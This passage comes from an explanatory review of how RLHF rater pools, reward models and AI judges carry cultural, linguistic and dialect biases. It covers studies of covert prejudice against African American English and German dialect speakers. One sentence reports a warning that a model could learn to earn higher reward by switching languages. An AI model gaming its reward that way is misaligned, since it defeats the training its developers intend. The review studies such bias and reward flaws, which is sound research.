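| Every rating, three-point scale | −0.225 |
| Every rating, two-point scale | −0.198 |
| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| First rater only | −0.146 |
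| Unanimous ratings only | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, but it also gave the model about three times as many training examples. Requiring full consensus left very few examples, because raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers. Averaging the ratings is a better comparison with majority voting, since both give at most one label per answer. Averaging still did much better, which suggests that the strength of a minority's objection is useful information.

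The advantage of the five-point scale is less certain. All participants used five points, and the researchers merged the categories afterwards. They dropped neutral ratings from the two-point version, so it also had less data.

In a final comparison, Ali and colleagues trained models on toxicity and emotional awareness together. DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 0.084. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which rewards answers that score above the average of several attempts, reduced toxicity by only 0.020 and raised emotional awareness by 0.029. Training on toxicity alone had reduced toxicity by 0.243, so toxicity fell less when emotional awareness was added as a second goal.

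None of these experiments measured whether minority raters were happier with the result. Lower toxicity is a benefit, but a less toxic model can still fail to reflect the judgements of outvoted raters.

### How much culture explains

A pool of raters can have the right mix of ages, genders and ethnicities and still come from one country. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) screened 1,062 records and found only eight safety datasets that recorded raters' countries as well as their demographics. PRISM and the part of DICES with American and Indian raters were among them.

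They grouped countries into cultural zones with the Inglehart-Welzel map, which uses the World Values Survey to place each country on two axes. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on survival to an emphasis on self-expression. They then fitted a model of this form:

rating = baseline + demographics + cultural zone + rater's own tendency + item's severity + error

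The terms for the rater and the item prevent one harsh rater or one shocking post from looking like a cultural effect. Adding the cultural zone to a model that already included demographics improved the fit in six of the eight datasets. Across all eight, it explained an average of 4.6% of the differences between raters that demographics did not explain. Culture therefore has a detectable effect, but people from the same zone differ a great deal.

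A small average effect can hide large disagreements about particular items. Saakyan and colleagues divided the map into quadrants and looked for items that a majority in exactly one quadrant would probably call unsafe. For example, all five raters from traditional, self-expressive countries objected to a comment that began "Disgusting!" and attacked the Roman Catholic Church, while none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did.

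The method estimates the chance that most people in each quadrant would object, treating every rate of objection as equally likely before any votes. If five out of five people object in one quadrant and none out of eight object in another, those chances are 98% and 0.2%. The score is the chance that most people in the first quadrant would object multiplied by the chance that most in the second would not, which is about 0.98 here. The researchers counted any item that scored above 0.5 as culturally sensitive.

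About 10% of items passed this test in most of the datasets, but only about 3% did with a cut-off of 0.7. The method accepts as few as three votes from a quadrant, and two objections out of three give a 69% chance of a majority, so one person's vote can push an item over the lower cut-off but not the higher one. In several datasets, the researchers also counted any rating other than "completely safe" as unsafe. The 10% is therefore a rough estimate of how much a narrow pool would miss.

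The method also doesn't determine what to do with a sensitive item, so someone still has to decide which objections should count. Another sensitive item was a post congratulating Uganda on fighting "violent homosexuality". Eleven of 15 raters from secular, self-expressive countries found it harmful, compared with one of five from secular, survival-oriented countries. A developer who removed everything that any quadrant disliked would remove both this post and the criticism of the Church.

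The researchers recommend recruiting raters with quotas for cultural quadrant as well as age, gender and ethnicity. If surveying raters' values isn't possible, they advise using the country where a person was born or has lived longest, because a recent migrant's current address can be misleading. They also found that language models could not reliably stand in for raters from all four quadrants.

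### Whether demographics predict ratings

The case for quotas seems to depend on whether group membership predicts how people rate a text. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this with 147,297 ratings from 2,614 people, including the DICES ratings of 350 conversations. They trained Llama 3 8B to predict how a given person would rate a text. They gave some versions only the text, and gave others the rater's age, gender, race and education, or a unique ID number for the rater, as well.

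Demographics improved predictions for raters whose other ratings the model had seen in training, but the rater's identification number improved them much more. For new raters, demographics gave almost no improvement over the text alone. The gain for familiar raters came mainly from those with unusual combinations of traits. If a dataset has only one Asian woman in her sixties with a doctorate, that description identifies her, so the model learns how she rates rather than how women like her rate.

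Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that earlier studies failed because they used one trait at a time. Their own model combined eight, including education and political ideology. On a measure that balances missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.725 for hate speech, compared with 0.608 for a model that learned each rater's habits without demographics.

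This result does not refute the earlier one, because the researchers separated the training and test data by text and not by person. Nearly all the raters in the hate-speech test had also supplied training examples, so a combination of eight traits could again have identified individual raters. The gain also depends on which software encodes the text. With RoBERTa, a text-only model scored 0.702 on hate speech and the researchers' model scored 0.710. On toxicity, the scores were 0.613 and 0.645.

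Zhang and Çöltekin also found that their model's internal map placed raters with the same education or ideology close together. But the model builds that map from these traits, so raters who share them would tend to be close together anyway.

A third possibility is that a rater's trait matters only for certain texts. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) looked for such combinations in four datasets of harmful language. Its regression shrinks weak effects towards zero and allows for differences between individual raters and items. In the two datasets analysed in full, no rater trait had a clear effect by itself, but in one of them hateful words raised older people's ratings of offensiveness more than younger people's. The patterns varied a lot between datasets, so a rater quota that works for one task may not work for another.

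These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a trait that barely helps predict one person's rating can still decide a label set by majority vote. Suppose that 55% of group A and 45% of group B find an answer offensive. Knowing someone's group lets you guess their rating correctly only 55% of the time. But a panel of 101 people from group A would label the answer offensive about 84% of the time, compared with 16% for a panel from group B.

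Quotas are therefore worth having even if Orlikowski and colleagues are right, but two or three people can't represent a group. A developer needs enough raters from each group to see how much members of the same group disagree, and should have all the raters judge a shared set of answers. If the groups disagree only on certain subjects, as Maurer and colleagues found for certain words, the developer should spend the rest of the budget on extra ratings for those subjects. Giving each rater an anonymous ID lets the developer check whether a disagreement is between groups or comes from a few unusually strict people.

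## Testing reward models and AI judges

During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores every answer the language model writes, far more than any group of raters could read. A small preference in the reward model can therefore affect all of training, whether or not the raters shared it. This preference is also easier to measure than a rater's, because a reward model can score any text and always gives the same text the same score.

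### How to score paired texts

An auditor needs requests with answers in standard English, and AAE versions of those answers with the same meaning. For each request x, the reward model scores both versions:

gap = r(x, standard version) − r(x, AAE version)

Reward models use different scales, so the auditor divides the average gap by the standard deviation of the gaps. This gives an effect size, Cohen's d. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the gaps follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.5 means the standard version scores higher in about 69% of pairs.

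Both answers must respond to the same request, because the Bradley-Terry rule uses only the difference between their scores, so any points added equally to both cancel out. A difference in scores between requests matters only if developers compare scores with a fixed cut-off, for example to filter training data.

The auditor should also measure how often the reward model agrees with human choices. This requires pairs of answers in each variety for which people have already picked the better answer. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives that answer the higher score. Accuracy and the average score gap can give different results. A reward model that subtracts a point from every AAE answer can still rank AAE answers correctly among themselves, and one with an average gap of zero may be unable to tell a good AAE answer from a bad one.

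Tests need to control for length, because it can affect scores regardless of dialect. Matching word counts is not enough, because token counts can still differ. *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) found that AAE tweets took about 0.07 more tokens per word than rewrites in standard English. For a model trained with DPO, the implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so each extra token adds a term.

The auditor also needs to control for translation errors, and can do so by adding misspellings to the standard version until it has as many odd spellings as the AAE translation. If the misspelled version loses as many points as the AAE translation, the lower scores may be due to unfamiliar spelling rather than dialect.

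### Seventeen reward models and AAE

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 open reward models with roughly 2 to 20 billion parameters. For the five trained with DPO, the researchers calculated a text's reward from the ratio of its probability after DPO training to its probability before.

Most of the test material came from RewardBench, a set of requests that each have a preferred and a rejected answer. After items containing computer code were removed, 1,843 remained. People chose some of the preferred answers, but others were labeled as preferred on the assumption that a stronger model's answer is better than a weaker one's.

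Software translated the requests and answers into African American English (AAE). Ten rules changed the grammar, such as by dropping "is", and ten more changed the spelling to reflect pronunciation. In earlier studies, AAE speakers judged each grammar rule at least 91% accurate. They rated respelled texts 4.7 out of 5 for keeping the meaning, but only 3.0 for naturalness.

The researchers first tested whether 17 reward models predict preferences as accurately in AAE. All were less accurate on the AAE text, by 1 to 7 percentage points (4 on average), and the drop was statistically significant for 12.

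They then tested whether reward models prefer standard English texts to AAE ones, and whether the dialect of the request changes which reply scores higher. For the first test, they also used 2,365 human-written pairs, mostly tweets. The table shows how many reward models had a statistically significant preference. A positive effect size means a preference for standard English.

| Comparison | Favour standard | Favour AAE | Effect sizes |
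|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-translated texts | 17 | 0 | 0.44 to 1.03 |
| Human-written texts | 6 | 9 | −0.65 to 0.34 |
| Replies to a standard request, machine-translated | 17 | 0 | 0.39 to 0.96 |
| Replies to an AAE request, machine-translated | 17 | 0 | 0.34 to 0.85 |

The reward models favoured standard English replies almost as strongly after an AAE request (average effect size 0.57) as after a standard one (0.62). Training with them would therefore tend to shift replies towards standard English even when the user writes in AAE. Some users may want that. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers rated an AAE chatbot as less trustworthy than a standard English one. But the shift would also affect users who want replies in AAE.

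### What machine translation did to the result

Only the second row of the table is free of machine translation, and it shows no consistent preference for standard English. The translation software often produced text that hardly anyone would write. One answer became "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5." In others, "ways to manage" became "wase to manned" and "inclusive" became "inclusify". A reward model that gives garbled text lower scores could produce the large effects in the other rows without responding to dialect.

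Translation can also reduce accuracy by itself when the rejected answer is too short for the rules to change. The preferred answer then picks up all the errors, so a penalty for errors can reverse the ranking. The rejected answer to the division problem, for example, was just "22.5". In another item, the preferred answer politely refused to reveal a partner's phone PIN, and the rejected one was "1234". Repeating the test on answers of similar length would show how much of the four-point fall comes from this difference in length.

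The tweet-trained dialect classifier's average probability of AAE for the preferred answers rose only from 0.06 to 0.10 after translation, compared with 0.39 for the human-written AAE. The classifier is unreliable, but this result is consistent with the translations having many odd spellings and little of the vocabulary of real AAE.

The human-written pairs also have problems. Because tweets are not answers, the researchers had to leave the request blank. For most pairs, crowd workers wrote the standard version, which may read less naturally than the original tweet. The three strongest preferences for AAE also came from models trained with DPO, so how the score was calculated may have affected the result.

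*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that tests with synthetic AAE underestimate the effects of real AAE. In an example from a real tweet, five of six language models preferred to follow "But I ain't doing no dishes" with "I'm going to stay in my room" rather than "Imma stay in my room". Both concerns can be right, because translation rules leave out features that speakers use, which can hide a bias, and add spellings that they don't use, which can exaggerate one.

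Elle tested ten newer reward models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on reasoning problems written in both standard English and African American English (AAE). Each problem came with the same correct answer in both versions. Eight of the models had a statistically significant gap in scores between the two versions. On average, scores were higher in standard English for algorithm problems and in AAE for logic and planning problems. The effect size did not exceed 0.25 on any task.

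Only the request changed, so these gaps would cancel out in training and don't show which dialect a model would learn to write. They are evidence against the idea that reward models penalise AAE wherever it appears. The evidence that reward models are less accurate on AAE is therefore stronger than the evidence that they generally disfavour it, though both claims need to be tested with requests and answers written by AAE speakers.

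### Values inherited from the base model

One of Elle's results suggests that the starting model affects which dialect a reward model favors. Among reward models from the research institute AI2, one built on a Llama base model scored requests in standard English higher on average, while one built on the instruction-tuned version scored requests in African American English (AAE) higher.

Developers usually make a reward model from an existing language model. They replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number, then train the model on preference data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) investigated how much of the original model's leanings remain after this training.

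One study tested ten leading open reward models, all built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, with 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Half of the versions asked about the best thing and half about the worst. For each question, the study ranked possible one-word answers by their scores, so that models with different scoring scales could be compared.

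Psychologists' lists classify 263 of the words as either agency words, which concern individual goals (such as "success" and "skills"), or communion words, which concern relationships (such as "love" and "friends"). For the positive questions, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the question about the worst thing ever. The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43.

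This difference is only relative, because communion words outnumbered agency words on average among the ten highest-scoring tokens for both groups of reward models. Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

The researchers also used a list of 2,040 words about morality. For the positive questions, Llama-based reward models gave higher ranks to words about authority and fairness, and Gemma-based ones to words about care, loyalty and sanctity. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the pattern was the same when the question asked about the worst thing. Some of these differences may therefore reflect which words a model ranks highly regardless of the question, rather than which words it rates as good.

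### Tracing the difference back to pretraining

The split between agency and communion also appeared in the probabilities that a small Llama model and a small Gemma model gave the words, in both the base and instruction-tuned versions.

To compare the two families over their whole shared vocabulary, Christian and colleagues used the implicit reward from DPO, the log ratio of two models' probabilities, as if RLHF had turned Gemma into Llama. The raw ratio can be huge for tokens that neither model would ever produce, so the researchers weighted it by the average probability:

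score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p is the token's probability in Gemma and q is its probability in Llama. On the question of the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" had the highest score among about 85,500 tokens, and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama models (1 to 70 billion parameters) with Gemma models (2 to 27 billion).

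The released reward models could also have differed because of their preference data, so the researchers trained their own from a Llama model and a Gemma model, with identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant.

They repeated this with between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another dataset, Unified Feedback. The source of the data made little difference, but it took about 100,000 comparisons or more to reduce the gap between Llama and Gemma. Even that many did not close the gap between either family and reward models built on Qwen, a Chinese model family.

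Reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons still had a wide gap. That team's method is designed to preserve the language model's original abilities, and it may also preserve the model's leanings.

These experiments used small models and one-word answers, did not test dialect, and did not identify what in each company's pretraining caused the difference. But if other preferences persist in the same way, a few hundred choices from a new group of raters would probably not replace what the base model had learned.

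### When data and raters are hard to separate

If a reward model inherits preferences, the factor exp(r/β) in the formula for the optimum no longer carries the raters' influence alone. Treating r as a simple sum of the two sources gives

new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(r_raters / β) × exp(r_inherited / β)

When the reward model and the model being trained start from the same base model, that base model's pretraining corpus can count twice, in the first factor and the last. If they start from different base models, the reward model adds preferences learned from a corpus that the developer may never have seen.

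At a low β, a small gap in favour of standard wording that the reward model inherits from its base model can grow, just as a slight preference among raters can. Someone who compared the model before and after RLHF would see a clear shift and could easily blame the raters. A better check is to train reward models from several bases on the same preference data, as Christian and colleagues did, and then score the same AAE and standard answers with each. If the scores differ consistently between bases, the raters can't be the cause, because the preference data is the same.

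### Human preferences at second hand

The choices in preference data may also come from a model. According to *BabelJudge* (2026), language models routinely score other models' answers, including for RLHF, at a fraction of the cost of human raters. At least six of the 17 reward models in *Rejected Dialects* were trained on versions of UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated the answers.

OpenAI trained GPT-4 partly on human preferences. If another organisation trains a reward model on GPT-4's ratings, that model could pick up the preferences of OpenAI's raters, mixed with whatever GPT-4 learned in pretraining. A description of the people who worked on the new reward model would not reveal this, so an auditor should find out which model supplied the ratings and test that model as well.

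An AI judge is a language model instructed to evaluate text. Some judges score one answer at a time, and others choose between two.

### The same answers in 23 languages

Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, gave four AI judges and four reward models the same requests and answers in 23 languages. On a scale from 1 to 5, the judges' average scores differed by about 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages. Hindi and Hebrew were near the top, while Italian, French and Spanish were near the bottom. The reward models gave English the lowest average score and tended to give higher scores to languages with a smaller share of Common Crawl (rank correlation −0.81).

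Testing whether an evaluator picks the better of two answers in the same language, the usual check, would miss a bias toward one language. Many of the evaluators chose correctly more than 90% of the time. But when the researchers applied one cut-off to all languages, set so that half of all answers passed, the pass rates of some reward models differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages. A fixed bonus for Hindi cancels out when both answers are in Hindi, but not when a filter compares each answer with the same cut-off.

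The pattern also appeared in two stronger judges. GPT-4.1-mini's average scores varied by about 0.6 points between languages, and a Qwen model's varied by up to 1.3.

The researchers say professional translators translated the benchmark, but *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as machine-translated. Translation errors would be more likely to lower scores in rarer languages than to raise them, so they probably don't explain the result. Uncertainty may be one cause, since evaluators tended to give higher scores to text that was harder for their underlying models to predict. But language still affected scores after the researchers controlled for this.

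Zhou, Resck and colleagues warn that a model could learn to earn higher rewards by switching languages. Their main test doesn't establish this, because they translated each request along with its answer, so the request's language could have caused the difference in scores. If a reward model gave the same bonus to every answer to a Hindi request, a Hindi answer would not score higher than an English answer to the same request.

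### Why side-by-side comparisons can differ

In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had seven judges compare answers in different languages. They gave the judges a correct and an incorrect answer to each of 11,478 multiple-choice questions, available in 15 languages, and told them to ignore the language. When one answer was in English and the other was not, most judges favoured the English one if the question was also in English. If the question was in the other language, the preference varied between judges.

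When both answers were in the same language, accuracy was highest for European languages and lowest for Swahili and Yoruba. Accuracy varied less between languages in mathematics and engineering than in psychology, business and economics.

The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other, because a judge could be lenient towards a Hindi answer when rating it alone and still prefer English in a direct comparison. The tasks also differed, since one study used full answers and the other used short multiple-choice options.

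Side-by-side comparison can also amplify dialect bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three chat models rate 2,019 of the tweet pairs from *Rejected Dialects* for traits such as articulation and rudeness, with the two versions of each tweet shown either separately or together. Showing both versions together increased DeepSeek-V3's effect sizes by about 52% on average. The increase was not consistent across other versions of Llama they tried.

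These figures don't measure bias in preference data, because rating a tweet for rudeness is a different task from choosing the more helpful answer. But raters and AI judges usually produce preference data by comparing two answers, so a test that only scores answers separately could underestimate the bias that enters training.

### Judging answers about culture

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark to test whether an evaluator knows what is appropriate in a particular country, which paired texts can't measure. It has 8,576 prompts for ten cultures, covering everyday knowledge, values, safety and language. For each prompt, the evaluator has to pick the one suitable answer out of four, so random guessing would average 25%. The best evaluator, a large Qwen model, averaged 76.5%, and values were the hardest subject.

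The researchers then altered some answers about everyday life. Changing the cultural content should affect a score more than rewording a sentence or removing the culture's name. The best evaluators' scores followed this pattern, but weaker evaluators' scores changed more with the superficial edits.

Agreement with local people also varies. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) compared AI judges' ratings of AI-generated stories with ratings by representatives of five African communities. For Hausa stories, four of the judges, including GPT-5.5, had correlations of between 0.67 and 0.80 with the community's ratings. For AmaXhosa stories, no judge had a statistically significant correlation after correction for multiple tests. The AmaXhosa representatives agreed with one another moderately well, so disagreement among them is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In *Jury Duty* (2026), which used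 culturally ambiguous images, the AI judges' average rating was similar to that of American raters.

To find out whether these differences affect trained models, Zhang and colleagues trained the same language model with 17 reward models. The reward models' scores on the cultural benchmark accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the trained models' cultural performance, while their scores on a general multilingual benchmark accounted for less than 10%. GPT-4o helped write the cultural benchmark's questions and also rated some of the trained models' answers, so the link could partly reflect how GPT-4o represents each culture. However, *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024) found that one reward model's strong preference for the United States did not seem to pass to the model trained with it.

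## Testing how a model treats dialect speakers

Reward models and AI judges score texts, but people also use finished models to judge the writers, for example when sorting job applications. A model can give a user good advice and still judge that user unfavorably, so an auditor has to ask the model about the writers of texts that differ only in dialect.

### From recorded voices to matched texts

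Social psychologists had the same problem with people, who often hide a prejudice when a researcher asks about it directly. In 1960, Wallace Lambert and colleagues recorded bilingual speakers in Montreal reading the same passage in English and in French. Listeners rated the personality behind each voice without knowing they were hearing the same speakers twice, so any difference between a speaker's two ratings had to come from the language. Sociolinguists later used this method, called the matched-guise technique, to study AAE. In one experiment, listeners judged a Black speaker giving an alibi as more criminal, less educated and less trustworthy in AAE than in Standard American English.

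A matched-text test compares a model's responses to the same content written in two dialects. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues used pairs such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". They put each version into an unfinished sentence, such as "A person who says '…' tends to be", and recorded the probability a model gave each possible next word. The method also works with other signals, such as surnames that indicate caste.

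A word's association score is an average log ratio:

score(word) = average over all pairs of log( P(word after AAE text) / P(word after standard text) )

Here are three pairs with invented probabilities for "lazy":

| Pair | After AAE text | After standard text | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30% | 0.20% | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.24% | 0.20% | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.00 |

The average is about 0.20, and exp(0.20) is about 1.22, so "lazy" is typically 22% more probable after the AAE text. A negative score would mean that the word is typically more probable after the standard English text. Because the score uses logarithms, a doubling in one pair and a halving in another cancel out.

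The score doesn't depend on how common a word is. If a model used "lazy" twice as often everywhere, both probabilities would double and the ratio would stay the same. For the same reason, the score doesn't measure how likely the model was to choose the word. In this example, the model would choose a different word at least 99.7% of the time.

### What twelve older models associated with AAE

Hofmann and colleagues tested twelve models, all now outdated: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two sizes of RoBERTa, and four sizes each of GPT-2 and T5. They used 2,019 AAE tweets that crowd workers had translated into standard English, the same pairs that Kondapally and colleagues later had chat models rate. They also used 2,000 unrelated tweets, half in each dialect, because applicants who write in different dialects usually write about different things. The researchers worded the unfinished sentence nine ways so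 that the results would not depend on the quirks of a single prompt.

The adjectives came from the Princeton Trilogy, studies from 1933, 1951 and 1969 in which Americans picked the five words from a list of 84 that best described an ethnic group. Another team repeated the study in 2012. The researchers testing the models used only 37 of the 84 adjectives because the others were not single tokens in every model's vocabulary. To measure overt bias, they replaced the tweets with phrases such as "a person who is Black".

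| Source | Strongest associations |
|---|---|
| Americans in 1933, about Black people | lazy, ignorant, musical, religious, stupid |
| Americans in 2012, about Black people | loud, loyal, musical, religious, aggressive |
| GPT-4, when the prompt names the race | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant |
| GPT-4, when the prompt has AAE text | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |
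| GPT-3.5, when the prompt has AAE text | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |

A test that only named the race would therefore have found that GPT-4 gave very favorable descriptions. The covert associations matched the human answers from 1933 best and those from 2012 worst. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and chance gives 0.16, GPT-3.5 scored 0.47 for 1933 and 0.23 for 2012.

Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the models' covert stereotypes were more negative than any that researchers have recorded in people. This comparison is looser than it sounds, because the students chose words that fitted a group. The score instead ranks words by how much their probability changes between two texts, so a word can rank first and still be improbable.

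Some of the pairs also differ in more than dialect. The study's preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), prints five pairs. In one, the AAE tweet has a slur that Black speakers have reclaimed and the translation has "guy". That difference could explain a higher score for "rude" even if the model didn't react to the grammar. In another, a crowd worker translated "finna", which means "about to", as "finally".

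### Jobs, convictions and death sentences

To study employment, the researchers replaced the adjectives with 84 occupations. The jobs with the weakest link to AAE, such as professor, psychologist and economist, required a degree. Those with the strongest link included cook, soldier, guard, singer and comedian. Across the 65 jobs with a prestige rating, on a scale from 1 to 9, each 0.1 increase in the score for association with AAE went with a rating about 0.8 points lower. This score explained 19% of the variation in prestige.

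The preprint's results for each model give less support for this finding in newer models. In GPT-3.5, the link with prestige explained only 2% of the variation and was not statistically significant. The analysis excluded GPT-4 because OpenAI revealed probabilities for only the five most likely words. The evidence that AAE lowered the prestige of the jobs a model suggested therefore comes from GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5.

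For the criminal cases, the researchers used tweets that had nothing to do with any crime. The first prompt described someone accused of an unspecified crime, quoted a tweet as the person's statement, and ended with "He should be", "She should be" or "They should be". The researchers compared the probabilities of "convicted" and "acquitted", after adjusting for how probable each word was without any statement, and counted the higher one as the verdict. In a second prompt, the person had committed first-degree murder, and they compared "life" with "death".

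| Model | Convictions: AAE / standard | Death sentences: AAE / standard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67.3% / 63.6% | 39.4% / 29.2% |
| RoBERTa | 72.7% / 60.9% | 33.4% / 30.0% |
| T5 | Not tested | 13.1% / 13.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.5% / 34.5% | 41.0% / 30.2% |
| GPT-4 | 49.8% / 35.3% | 10.5% / 6.2% |
| All versions | 68.7% / 62.1% | 27.7% / 22.8% |

The direction of the effect was consistent across model families, but the smaller RoBERTa and one small T5 chose death more often after standard English. The gaps also varied with subject matter. The overall gap in death sentences was 3 points with matched tweets and 8.5 with unrelated tweets. The gap in convictions was larger with matched tweets, at 8.5 points against 2.7 with unrelated ones.

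### What size and human feedback changed

To compare models of different sizes, Hofmann and colleagues calculated a "stereotype strength". They averaged the association scores of the adjectives the 1933 students had applied to Black people and subtracted the average for the other adjectives. A strength of 0.10 means the stereotypical words gained about 10% in probability relative to the rest.

They report that larger models were more covertly biased. The strength rose from 0.12 to 0.17 between the two sizes of RoBERTa and from almost zero to 0.11 across the four sizes of T5. But it barely changed in GPT-2 (0.087 in the smallest version and 0.089 in the largest, which has 13 times as many parameters). GPT-3.5 had the highest strength, 0.19, but it differed from the others in its data and training as well as its size. Greater size clearly didn't remove the bias, but the evidence that it made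 the bias worse is mixed.

To measure the effect of human feedback, they compared GPT-3.5 with its predecessor GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained without it. When the prompt named the race, the favourability of the top adjectives for Black people rose from −0.22 to 1.05, on a scale from −2 to 2. When the prompt used AAE text instead, favourability barely changed, from −1.15 to −1.03. Stereotype strength with AAE text went from 0.15 to 0.19, a difference that chance could easily produce. Human feedback therefore widened the gap between overt and covert bias by improving the overt answers. The study doesn't establish that it made the covert answers worse.

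### Race, or only informality?

Even if all these numbers are correct, a model could give AAE a high score for "lazy" without connecting it to Black speakers. AAE tweets are casual, and their spelling may suggest a young writer. People often call casual or young writers lazy or rude, so the training text presumably contains that association too.

Hofmann and colleagues ran control experiments that measured stereotype strength for other departures from standard English. These measurements can be compared only within the same type of material.

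| Material | Version compared with standard English | Stereotype strength |
|---|---|---|
| Short stories | AAE | 0.029 |
| | Appalachian English | 0.015 |
| | Indian English | 0.006 |
| Tweets | AAE | 0.097 |
| | Standard English with random errors | 0.048 |
| Single phrases | "she be drinking" | 0.111 |
| | "she finna help" | 0.070 |
| | "she parking" | 0.058 |
| | "she sing" | 0.013 |
| | "he am going" (not a feature of AAE) | −0.005 |

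There is good evidence that the models responded to something specific to AAE rather than to errors in general. Tweets with random errors scored half as high as AAE tweets, even though they were much harder for the models to predict. An invented error, "he am going", had no effect. Sentences with at least three AAE features had more than twice the effect of sentences with one.

That doesn't fully answer the objection, though. Random errors and Appalachian English each produced an effect about half as strong as AAE did, so a good part of the AAE effect may be a reaction to non-standard text in general. None of the controls was ordinary casual English by a young White writer. The closest was the comparison of "she finna help" with "she's gonna help", which are both informal, but most of that effect came from RoBERTa, and it was not significant in T5. Kou and colleagues' informal Standard English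 versions would be a better control.

In the ticket request, "who keep dragging me" has the same feature as "she sing", the weakest of the eight AAE features that the researchers tested. Its strength of 0.013 amounts to a change of about 1%. An auditor who tested only that feature might find nothing, even though testing "she be drinking" would show a clear effect. The researchers ran these controls only on GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, so the results don't show what GPT-4 was responding to.

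### From single words to decisions

Another objection is that a word's probability may not predict a model's decision in practice. Someone who uses a model to screen applicants gives it a CV and instructions, and reads a full answer. Hofmann and colleagues give the model no evidence except a tweet, and they derive the "verdict" by comparing the probabilities of two words that the model might never have written. The evidence in a real case file could outweigh the effect of dialect, or the effect could persist in close cases, but the experiment doesn't test which. The researchers say that they wanted to isolate the influence of dialect and that they don't support using models as judges.

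Forcing a choice can also make a small tendency look large. Suppose that a model's log odds of "convicted" over "acquitted" are normally distributed across tweets in standard English, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2. If the model must pick the likelier word, it convicts half of the writers. If AAE adds 0.1 to the log odds, the probability of "convicted" for a typical tweet rises only from 50% to 52.5%, but the share of writers convicted rises from 50% to 69%. GPT-4 might have declined to answer if the researchers hadn't adjusted its settings so that the two words would be among the five most likely.

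Forcing a model to choose can exaggerate the size of a bias, but it can't explain why the gap nearly always runs in the same direction. A model unaffected by dialect would convict writers of AAE and standard English equally often, even when forced to choose. A better test would offer "can't tell" as an option, have the model write a full answer, and report how often it abstained.

### German dialects, with encyclopedia articles

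*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses two of these objections. The study used 50 Wikipedia articles in each of seven regional varieties, including Bavarian, Alemannic and Low German. GPT-4o translated them into standard German, and a native speaker corrected the translations. Encyclopedia articles are not casual writing, so informality is a less likely explanation for the results than it is with tweets.

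They tested nine open models and GPT-5 Mini. In the first task, a model saw a text by Writer A and one by Writer B, then assigned each of ten adjectives to one of them. Five of the adjectives described a trait and five its opposite. The bias score is

bias = (share of the dialect writer's adjectives that fit the stereotype) + (share of the standard writer's adjectives that fit the opposite) − 1

If four of the five adjectives for the dialect writer mean "uneducated" and four of the five for the standard writer mean "educated", the score is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. A score of 0 means no pattern, and 1 means a perfect match with the stereotype.

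The second task is closer to a real decision. The model wrote a short profile of each writer and then made a recommendation for each, such as whether to visit a career fair stall hiring psychiatrists or one hiring farmworkers.

All ten models showed significant bias against dialect speakers in the first task, and all ten also showed it in their recommendations. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, consistently gave dialect writers the jobs that needed less education. Surveys find that Germans consider dialect speakers friendlier, but the models linked dialect with "unfriendly" in the adjective task, so they didn't simply copy German opinion.

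Some of the traits are more troubling than others. A model that recommends a house near open fields to a Bavarian writer may be making a reasonable guess, because dialect is more common in the German countryside, but it has no such basis for calling the writer careless. Both tasks also force the model to choose between two people. Because GPT-4o produced the first draft of every standard text, the models may partly have preferred prose that resembles their own. North Frisian and Saterland Frisian, two of the seven varieties, are usually counted as separate languages.

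### Ratings, one at a time and side by side

Kondapally and colleagues avoided the forced choice by asking for ratings from 1 to 5, so a model could give both tweets in a pair the same score. They used six pairs of opposite traits, such as politeness and rudeness, and took the majority result of five runs. They tested three post-trained models: Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model.

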